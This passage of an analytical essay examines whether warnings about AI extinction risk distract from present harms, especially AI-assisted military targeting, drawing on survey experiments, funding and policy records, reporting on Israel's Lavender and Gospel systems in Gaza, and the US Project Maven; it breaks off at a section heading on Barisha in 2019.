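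The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, who wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had given it up more than a year before the paper came out. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He did not think the evidence supported the second kind either, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

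### How far the result carries over to targeting

Hoes and Gilardi give biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs as examples of immediate harms. Their article does not discuss military uses of AI. The full wording of the headlines and statements is in an appendix and in their registered plans, but the published effects are for immediate harms as a group. Even if one statement had concerned weapons, readers could not tell from the table how people's views on targeting had changed.

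If reading about a rogue superintelligence does not make people think deepfakes matter less, there is some reason to expect that it would not make them think mistaken air strikes matter less either.

But targeting is less familiar than those harms. Most participants had probably heard of deepfakes and worried about their jobs before they saw any headline. Many people have never heard of software that scores residents on how likely they are to be fighters, and five headlines can hardly weaken a concern they don't have. The most plausible version of the critics' complaint is that talk of extinction prevents such a concern from forming, which an experiment on familiar harms can't detect.

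The experiment compared people who read existential headlines with people who read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace an article about something else. Comparing people who read about existential risk with people who read about immediate harms is a better test of the critics' claim. According to the LessWrong post, the chart shows that the existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If that's right, replacing an article about immediate harms with one about extinction does little to reduce concern about harms readers already know about. It could reduce concern about military targeting much more, because the missing article might have been the reader's only chance to learn that the targeting software exists.

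The public did not think much about extinction from AI in 2024. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in the UK to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters, compared with 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 58% for climate change. Since so few people named AI when asked directly about extinction, more than a year after the extinction statement, the worry was probably not displacing much else from public concern.

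People who want the public to act on AI risk have reached a similar view of their own messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages built around existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. The lack of personal connection is an obstacle for targeting too, because most Britons and Americans are also unlikely to connect an air strike on a house in Gaza to their own lives.

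### The finite pool of worry

The distraction argument is based on a more general hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton, coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" for this idea in 2006, according to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, and the phrase caught on after the financial crisis of 2008.

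The COVID-19 pandemic provided a good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues including Weber, used the pandemic to test separately whether worry is finite and whether attention is finite, two claims that the metaphor combines. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An earlier version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism.

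A British study of worry had a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern about climate change had diminished. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Their rating of how serious climate change was fell slightly, while the other measures did not change, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *What happens to climate concern in a global pandemic* (2021).

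Other researchers, however, took data from the pandemic as support for the hypothesis. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes their study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, which found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger. But the tone of tweets can also change because different people are tweeting or because they are tweeting about different things, so Evensen's method of asking the same people twice is a better way to measure worry.

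In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate harms, and people necessarily pay attention to a harm while rating it. The experiments therefore tested worry, which seems not to be finite, but didn't test attention, which may be. Extinction warnings could leave people just as worried about targeting whenever they think about it, but still cause them to think about it less often.

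A loss of attention might also reduce worry over time. In CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven said that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, while a risk they aren't attending to seems less important. His finding gives critics a way to explain how concern about extinction could make people worry less about military targeting. It also explains why a survey would miss this effect, because asking about a harm briefly draws attention back to it.

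A rival hypothesis, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation, is that worry about one danger increases worry about others. The increases in the Zurich table fit this better than a finite pool of worry, though most are too small to be sure of. Such an effect is also more plausible between two dangers of one technology than between a virus and the climate.

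If attention is finite, a war in which one side uses AI to find targets might also draw attention away from extinction risk. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some studies in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, but it describes the evidence for the finite pool as mixed overall.

### Editors, funders and legislators

The Zurich experiments provide little evidence about institutions, because survey respondents can give every danger the highest rating, while editors, funders and legislators have to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some answers that involve a choice or a little effort, such as rankings of the risks, willingness to sign a petition and support for particular policies. But their published effects for the distraction hypothesis come from the rating scales. They have deposited their data, so someone could check whether the rankings changed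 even though the ratings did not.

The experiments also measured only the public's immediate reaction to headlines, so they can't show longer-term effects on legislators. A legislator who hears about superintelligence for years may hire staff and set up committees in response, and these remain after the original worry fades. An adviser hired to work on one subject, for example, will go on producing briefings about it.

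Evidence about institutions has to come from what they did. The 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues relied on looked at searches, social media, grants and policy. Its author, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about existential risk, considered each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that existential risk had drawn attention or resources away from present harms. The four kinds don't all show the same thing about weapons.

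**Searches.** The analysis compared Google searches for fourteen topics before and after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came within eleven weeks. The topics were four subjects of concern, five critics of the industry and five organisations. Searches rose for eleven of them. "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, and "copyright" by 1.3. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons", the only military topic, fell the most, by half a standard deviation.

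The critics would have predicted that fall, but it could have had other causes. The author therefore estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for each topic, assuming that those searches also depend on interest in AI generally and on unrelated causes. By this estimate, interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for autonomous weapons (+0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30). It did seem to reduce searches for copyright (−0.3) and, very slightly, for AI ethics (−0.1), and to increase searches for Emily Bender (+0.4), one of the best-known critics of extinction talk. The author conceded that the assumptions were unrealistic. Also, people who search Google for "lethal autonomous weapons" are probably not looking for software that proposes targets to an analyst.

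Critics of the AI industry gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump around that time or just after. Arguing with people who warned of extinction seems to have been good publicity. But in 2023 the critics mostly weren't talking about military targeting, so the publicity did less for the victims of air strikes than it could have.

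**Grants.** The Ford Foundation, a large funder of groups working on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms over an unspecified period. Funding did not suddenly collapse, though some of the decisions may have predated the extinction statement, since grants take months to arrange.

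None of this money went to an organisation whose main work is recording deaths from air strikes or campaigning against autonomous weapons. To test the claim for targeting, someone would need to track the income of groups like Airwars and the weapons campaigns over several years, compare it with spending on AI safety, and look for donors who moved from one to the other, since totals alone would not show this.

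**Policy.** Members of Congress introduced bills in the second half of 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections, so extinction risk did not take up all their time. The AI Safety Summit that the British government held that November fits the critics' case better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes exist and work, but the summit's agenda doesn't show whether they do for military AI.

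Together these records make it hard to believe that extinction warnings caused any broad loss of attention to AI's present harms in 2023. They provide far less evidence about targeting, and the one military indicator among them fell for reasons nobody has established. They also predate the reporting on Lavender and the war with Iran, which gave editors and donors much more to pay attention to.

The attention of researchers is harder to measure, but two sources suggest that extinction risk had not come to dominate it either. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* with "Our survey suggests not". *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of posts on LessWrong, found that discussion moved strongly towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, even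 though LessWrong is the forum where one would most expect extinction to dominate. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the change did not come from one faction replacing another. Members kept their concern with extinction and were evidently able to take on new subjects, though the tangible risks they discussed may still be far removed from military targeting.

### Support for military AI among people who fear AI

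A survey of 9,000 people gives some reason to doubt the critics' assumption that if the public paid more attention to military AI, it would want less of it, or at least stricter rules. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had the polling company Ipsos question 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

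One of the six uses was identifying potential targets for air strikes, and few surveys cover targeting so directly. People in every country preferred non-lethal uses, such as planning evacuation routes, to lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, they were most accepting of decision support and least accepting of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system scored below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The public is therefore more uneasy about the autonomous weapon than about software that proposes targets to a person.

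Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support across the six uses, after allowing for differences such as age, education and how hawkish people were. This is a modest effect, since moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top goes with 0.6 points more support, compared with 2.7 for perceived benefits. But the effect is precisely estimated and fairly consistent across countries, and it holds even for the fully autonomous weapon.

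Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who fear AI because they think it is powerful may conclude that their own country needs it if rivals are building it. This resembles the worry in the *Nature* editorial that talk of doomsday would feed an arms race. Alternatively, people with high risk scores may simply think AI is important, for good and ill, and therefore take its military uses seriously. The survey questioned people only once, so Jungherr and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

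Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers for almost any statement, which would make unrelated answers rise together. This habit could also explain why confidence in the international order went with more support for military AI, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their model accounts for perceived benefits, which should remove part of this effect.

The risk score also combines four beliefs: that AI will destroy jobs, take control away from people, help parties manipulate voters, and possibly threaten humanity's existence. The result therefore can't show that fear of extinction specifically goes with support for targeting software, let alone that it causes it. Still, it weakens the critics' rarely defended assumption that attention to AI-assisted targeting leads to opposition. A newspaper could run twice as many articles on the subject and leave many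 of its readers convinced that their army should have more of the technology. Jungherr and colleagues found that people's views of military AI are predicted far better by how useful they think AI is in general than by principled objections to lethal machines. They suggest that everyday experience with smart devices may matter more than fear of killer robots.

### Where experts rank weapons

Experts spend more time than the public with arguments about extinction, so they might show more of the distortion that critics describe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may then revise their own over several rounds.

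The experts, who work on AI's largest dangers, still pay attention to weapons. They ranked weapons and cyberattacks third for expected severity over the next five years, behind dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves and reckless competition between developers or states. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among five risks to which they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce them. A catastrophe could be, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

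The category is broad, though. It covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and Saeri and colleagues give malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons as examples. Their severity scale also favours the largest disasters. A mistaken strike that killed 90 people would count as "substantial" harm, the same grade as a financial loss of a few million dollars. Hundreds of such strikes would fall well short of a million deaths. An expert who gave weapons a high score may have been thinking only of an engineered pathogen.

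## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel then bombed Gaza at a faster rate than in any of its earlier wars there, and software proposed many of the targets. Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) and *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for the first and six intelligence officers for the second, all of them unnamed.

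The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, including the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A military spokesman said in November 2023 that it produced targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the AI of its new targeting division had generated 100 a day during the 2021 war.

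According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active fighter. It learned what known fighters' data looked like and then searched for the same features in the rest of the population. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for a machine of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But people who flee bombing also move house and lose or swap their phones, so a war could make civilians' data look more like fighters' data.

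A source who worked with the data science team said that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, whose job is rescue, in the training data. Software that learns from their phone records will tend to flag other civilians who communicate in the same way.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters their family home. The officer can then mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined these three systems and a fourth, which monitors evacuations using mobile phone data, and found that all four relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

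### What the officers reported

The officers said that the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence for each name. The table shows how many people support each figure in +972's report, and what the Israeli military says on the same point.

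| Reported figure | Who reported it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four officers | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| About 10% marked in error | Several officers, citing the army's own sample | No AI system identifies operatives |
| About 20 seconds of review | One officer, "B.", about his own work | Analysts must examine each target independently |
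| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior fighter | Two officers, one for each number | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| More than 100 allowed for some senior commanders | Two officers | No strikes where expected harm is excessive |
| Only unguided bombs for junior fighters | Three officers | A clear majority of bombs are precision-guided |

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths began at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again. A. said that a limit of 20 applied for most of his service. According to E., the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. E.'s account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army gave Lavender blanket approval two weeks into the war, and even harder to reconcile with another source's claim that the army began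 tracking everyone on the list only after ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units with different rules, or some may misremember. Either way, the figures describe practices that changed from week to week, not a fixed policy for the whole war.

### 3,700 people and 206 hours

If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong on it. Reviewing each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total, so ten officers working eight-hour shifts could approve the entire list in under three days.

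The 10% error rate comes from a sample, so its precision depends on how many names were checked. If staff checked 300, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The changing length of the list is a bigger problem. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number depended on "where you set the bar". On days without enough targets, officers lowered the bar, and the software then returned police and civil defence workers. People who only just pass a lower bar resemble known fighters less closely, so the error rate was probably higher when the list was longest.

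The 10% error rate may also leave out some mistakes. The sample tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. If the checkers counted a rescue worker on Hamas's payroll as a correct result, the rate excludes a kind of mistake that the duty of distinction forbids. Israel itself estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000, so even if Lavender had found every member, a list of 37,000 would have included about 7,000 other people. Some of these would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, but software is unlikely to find every member of a secretive organisation, so the number of people on the list who were outside Hamas was probably higher.

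At 20 seconds each, B. would have spent 12 minutes a day checking three dozen names, but the time may matter less than what he checked. He listened for a man's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man. B. said the most common error occurred when a fighter had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, any of whom could have a man's voice. He called himself a "stamp of approval" with no added value.

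None of this shows how many people on the list Israeli forces struck. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets of every kind by 10 November. It classed 1,329 of those from the first five days as "power targets", which +972's sources say include high-rises and public buildings that the army bombs to pressure civilians. At one listed man per target, the rest would cover at most 37% of the list, and many of them were tunnels, launchers and command posts. B. said that "we took out thousands of people", which is consistent with this ceiling but doesn't narrow the estimate much.

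The limits on civilian deaths were the most an officer could accept without special permission, not averages or forecasts. Twenty deaths for each of 37,000 names would come to 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population, and the recorded toll after six months was a small fraction of that.

### The Israeli reply

The Israeli military (IDF) replied in a statement to the Guardian, which had reported the officers' accounts alongside +972. It said what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied using AI that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the same denial on 3 April, the day +972's report came out. Four days later, according to UPI (2024),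 the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. The military therefore does not dispute that Lavender exists, but it disputes the reports of what it does.

Some of the reply is compatible with the officers' account. The statement describes what "IDF directives" require of an analyst, while the officers describe what they did. Also, a list of people whom software rates as likely fighters is not a list of *confirmed* fighters. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary published on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the two accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

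The army's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 obtained footage and slides. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads during the 2021 war. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people make the final decision. But estimating who is a militant from likeness to known militants is prediction in the ordinary sense, and a serving officer described it months before the 2023 war. The lecture doesn't show that the army used the same machine in the way the six officers describe.

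The statement's response about bombs doesn't address the officers' claim. That claim concerned only junior fighters, on whom the army did not want to spend expensive bombs, and an overall figure for the war can't test it. CNN reported in December 2023 that, by American intelligence estimates, about 45% of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided, so a majority were guided, though hardly a "clear" one.

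*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played a fairly limited part in targeting, and wrote nine months into the war that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. The evidence suggested to him that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

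### How much of the harm came from software?

A. gave an example that helps to separate misidentification from other causes of civilian deaths. Each bombed house contains the target and ten civilians, and the bomb kills everyone inside. If Israeli forces bombed 100 such houses and Lavender had identified every target correctly, they would kill 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians. If ten of the 100 targets were civilians whom Lavender had marked by mistake, the dead would be 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians. Of those civilians, 110 would have died in the ten wrongly chosen houses and 900 in houses where Lavender was right.

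The example is hypothetical, and real houses held different numbers of people, not all of whom died. Still, it shows why a perfect list would not have prevented most of the deaths in strikes like these. Nine of every ten civilians in the example would have died anyway, because the army attacked men at home with their families under a rule permitting ten or more civilian deaths for one junior fighter. The officers said that the army chose homes because its surveillance could easily link each man to a house, and that in most cases no military activity took place there.

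Israel had bombed family homes long before these systems existed. In 2002 it dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's military wing, killing him along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After an outcry in Israel and abroad, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb the next year against a meeting of Hamas leaders, who escaped. Strikes on homes were common by the 2014 war, when human planners worked without Lavender. The Associated Press found that about 89% of the people killed in these strikes were unarmed residents, a share close to the one in A.'s example.

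In October 2023 the army relaxed its rules on several kinds of strike. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that it no longer fired a small warning shot at the roof "where there is an enemy". Sources said the army had previously bombed high-rises only after residents had left. On 25 October Israel destroyed the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning, according to residents, who said about 120 people were buried under the rubble. Nobody has shown whether the Gospel or other software proposed that building. Even if it did, a person would still have decided not to warn the families inside.

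The deadliest strikes the officers described had little to do with Lavender. One source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade. Before the war, intelligence staff had compiled evidence on senior men like him one by one, and they still had time to do so after it began. Peter Gersten, an American general, said in 2021 that in the campaign against Islamic State he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

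The order of events also counts against blaming Lavender for the early deaths. +972 reports that by the 14th day of bombing, people in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. The army gave Lavender blanket approval, dropping the requirement to check its choices, only at about that time. Officers had already used Lavender as an aid, and the army used the Gospel from the start, so software may have contributed to some of these deaths.

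Where the software probably mattered most was in the number of strikes. These are the targets that Israel attacked in five campaigns, as +972 gives them:

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

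Sources said the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks in both 2014 and 2021. In 2023 it kept up about three times that pace for longer. Intelligence staff who investigated each man by hand could manage a few dozen names, so the army could hardly have listed tens of thousands of junior fighters without automation.

The 2021 row complicates this explanation. Kochavi said AI was already generating 100 targets a day in that war, yet the air force attacked no faster than in 2008 or 2012. The difference in 2023 was greater demand for targets. The army declared every member of Hamas's military wing a legitimate target at home, whatever his rank, and then found that it did not know who most of them were or where to find them. B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because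 the number of attacks had fallen. Carrying out the policy required long lists of targets, which the software made possible. Without the software, commanders might have bombed fewer homes, or bombed more high-rises instead.

Software may also have made approval psychologically easier. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." In *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War*, a piece for a newsletter critical of AI hype, Alex (2024) takes this remark as evidence that the system's main use is deniability, since an army can point to it to justify killing whole families. Alex writes that "the technology is not the issue" and that a far simpler statistical model would have served. This is right about deniability, which doesn't depend on how well the model works.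 It is less convincing about scale, because scoring more than two million people requires some automation, even if the model is simple. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham attributed the deaths of whole families to the systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

The share of civilians among the dead doesn't show how much each cause contributed. By the ceasefire of late November 2023, the authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 deaths, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. The Israeli military estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 fighters. These figures imply that 80% to 93% of the dead were civilians. The true share may be lower, because some dead fighters lay in tunnels or under rubble and were missing from the count. Hamas runs the authorities that supplied the total, though +972 says that their figures did not differ much from Israeli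 estimates. The total combines deaths from artillery, strikes on high-rises and strikes on homes, and doesn't identify the cases in which software had picked the target.

That gap affects the legal criticism too. In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs linked the AI systems to increased civilian casualties and spoke of crimes against humanity, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). They could be right about the crimes even if no one knows how many people would have lived had the army compiled its lists by hand. Investigators would need the target files, which, according to the sources, record the expected number of civilian deaths for each house. They could then compare files started by Lavender or the Gospel to those started by an analyst, and see whether the software's targets were worse or only more numerous.

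### Were people who warn of extinction silent?

Critics said at the time that people who had warned of extinction from AI were silent about Gaza. If true, this would be consistent with the claim that concern about extinction draws attention away from AI targeting, but it would not prove it.

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, covered Lavender in *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, "New Military AI Systems", on 1 May 2024, four weeks after +972's report. The newsletter explained how Lavender rates people, quoted B. on checking only that the target was a man, and said the system appeared to have limited human oversight. It also included the Israeli denial. The item came third, after one on AI companies that had not given the British government early access to their models and one on proposals in the US Senate. The first of those proposals dealt only with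 extreme risks.

The coverage was thin, however. The newsletter left out the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the bombing of men at home with their families, so readers would have learned that Israel had a worrying system but very little about what it had reportedly done to people. It treated Lavender mainly as an example of the general problem that human review might prevent errors but also slow an army down, and it acknowledged that human operators could make more mistakes than an AI working alone. The newsletter ended its discussion of military AI by calling for more work on the risk.

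Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later the Future of Life Institute, also spoke out about military AI. In a keynote speech on 29 April at an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, he called for a ban on such weapons, especially those that can target people, and described them as an existential threat, The Decoder reports. But the ban would not cover Lavender. Even Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, calls Lavender "not an autonomous weapon", although it also says the system raises the same concerns about dehumanisation and loss of control.

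People who work on weapons full-time faced the same complaint. Noor (2024), in *Extraordinary International Conference on Killer Robots and Killer AI*, accused the more than 140 states at a conference in Vienna of ignoring the use of AI in Gaza while they discussed rules for autonomous weapons. If the delegates avoided the subject, fear of superintelligence is an unlikely reason. They may have had diplomatic reasons, or the conference's remit may have been too narrow. Fortune (2024) had already written, the day after the Lavender report, that much of the coverage of warnings about AI in war had focused on "Terminator-style" autonomous weapons.

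The best record of how people preoccupied with extinction reacted to Lavender is a question that a user posted on LessWrong that April. *How does the ever-increasing use of AI in the military* asks how military AI affects readers' "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The user cited Lavender, the "permissive policy for casualties" and the companies that sell AI to armed forces, and found it strange to have heard so little discussion of them recently.

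One person answered, "It doesn't," explaining that on the usual argument for doom, an AI only moderately smarter than people could kill everyone very easily. People mostly disagree about whether developers will get the chance to notice and correct their mistakes before AI reaches that level, the person said, and military use has little bearing on this. Another said that militaries were training software to hit designated targets, whereas the danger lay in general intelligence, which the AI companies were pursuing directly. A third thought that targeting systems had little direct effect on the risk but might set bad precedents.

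These are reasonable answers to the question the user asked. Someone can think that Lavender doesn't change the odds of extinction and still think it is an atrocity. But the thread shows how concern about extinction can narrow what people discuss. When users judge every development by its effect on the probability of extinction, they notice software that helps kill thousands of people only if it changes that probability. One reply's writer went further, arguing that military AI might lower the risk because an accident that killed thousands of innocent people could persuade governments to regulate. The writer called this "a sad thing to think" and hoped for harmless demonstrations instead.

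Another user gave a different reason for voting against a comment in the thread. The comment relied heavily on a current political conflict, and the user said people reason badly about such conflicts once they have taken sides. Editors and researchers with no interest in extinction might avoid Gaza for the same reason, which could explain much of the silence the critics noticed.

Others directed the charge at governments. In May, GZERO Media's *AI and war* (2024) urged governments that were setting up a series of AI safety bodies to discuss military uses too. In June, a writer for Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, complained that the AI safety summit in Seoul had not addressed military uses, although Lavender was already showing the consequences of weak regulation in wartime. This version of the charge is stronger because official agendas are public, so anyone can check whether they included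 targeting. But they don't show whether extinction risk displaced targeting or governments would have kept their armed forces off the agenda anyway.

The charge that people who warn of extinction were silent about Gaza is therefore false as a general statement. The newsletter and the LessWrong thread do fit a weaker charge, that these people said little and said it in abstract terms. Neither source is evidence about Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or the hundreds of others who signed the 2023 statement. Testing the charge properly would require searching the signatories' posts, talks and interviews from the weeks after 3 April 2024, along with those of a similar group of AI researchers who had not signed. If the non-signatories said just as little about Lavender, worry about extinction would not be the explanation.

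## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

The United States had been using AI to look for possible targets for more than six years when the reports on Lavender appeared. Project Maven began because the military had too few people to watch its drone video. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* cites an estimate that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, collected about 700,000 hours of footage in 2017. A senior Pentagon official visiting Baghdad in 2016 learned that no one was analysing the video from smaller drones.

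Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to watch drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and in the demonstration it put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This persuaded the deputy secretary of defense to approve Project Maven in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book. (Kraus is now an editor at the Center for AI Safety, so at least one person there has written about targeting at length.) Maven's stated purpose was to sort footage, but Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to target people and objects with AI.

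The Maven team sent its first algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because it knew a commander there and partly because a failure "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". So the public already paid little attention to strikes in Somalia more than five years before the extinction statement, and the team took advantage of this.

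### How well the software worked

Maven's computer vision drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings. It examined each frame of a video separately, so it might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the boxes flicker. It also drew far too many boxes. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet" in Somalia, where special operations troops disconnected it.

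The team then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a filled shape, since a filled shape could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Some analysts accepted the software after it marked someone hiding in bushes during a live raid whom no human had spotted.

The published accuracy figures come from different periods:

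- **From December 2017.** Modern War Institute puts the accuracy of the first detections at around 50%, and adds that the software had trouble telling men, women and children apart. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. In unfamiliar terrain the first generation of models scored below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Those last two figures are not specific to Somalia.
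- **After October 2023.** *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, written during the war in Gaza, reports tests in which Maven identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%.
- **March 2026.** The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) repeats a warning that US officials had given Bloomberg, that accuracy can drop below 30% in some conditions.

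The 50% figure seems to be the share of the software's boxes that were right, and the 60% figure the share of real objects that it found, so the two don't show a steady improvement. A program that marked every shadow would find every truck and still be wrong most of the time. Neither figure gives the share of strikes that hit the wrong person, because people look at the video before anyone fires.

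### Barisha, October 2019

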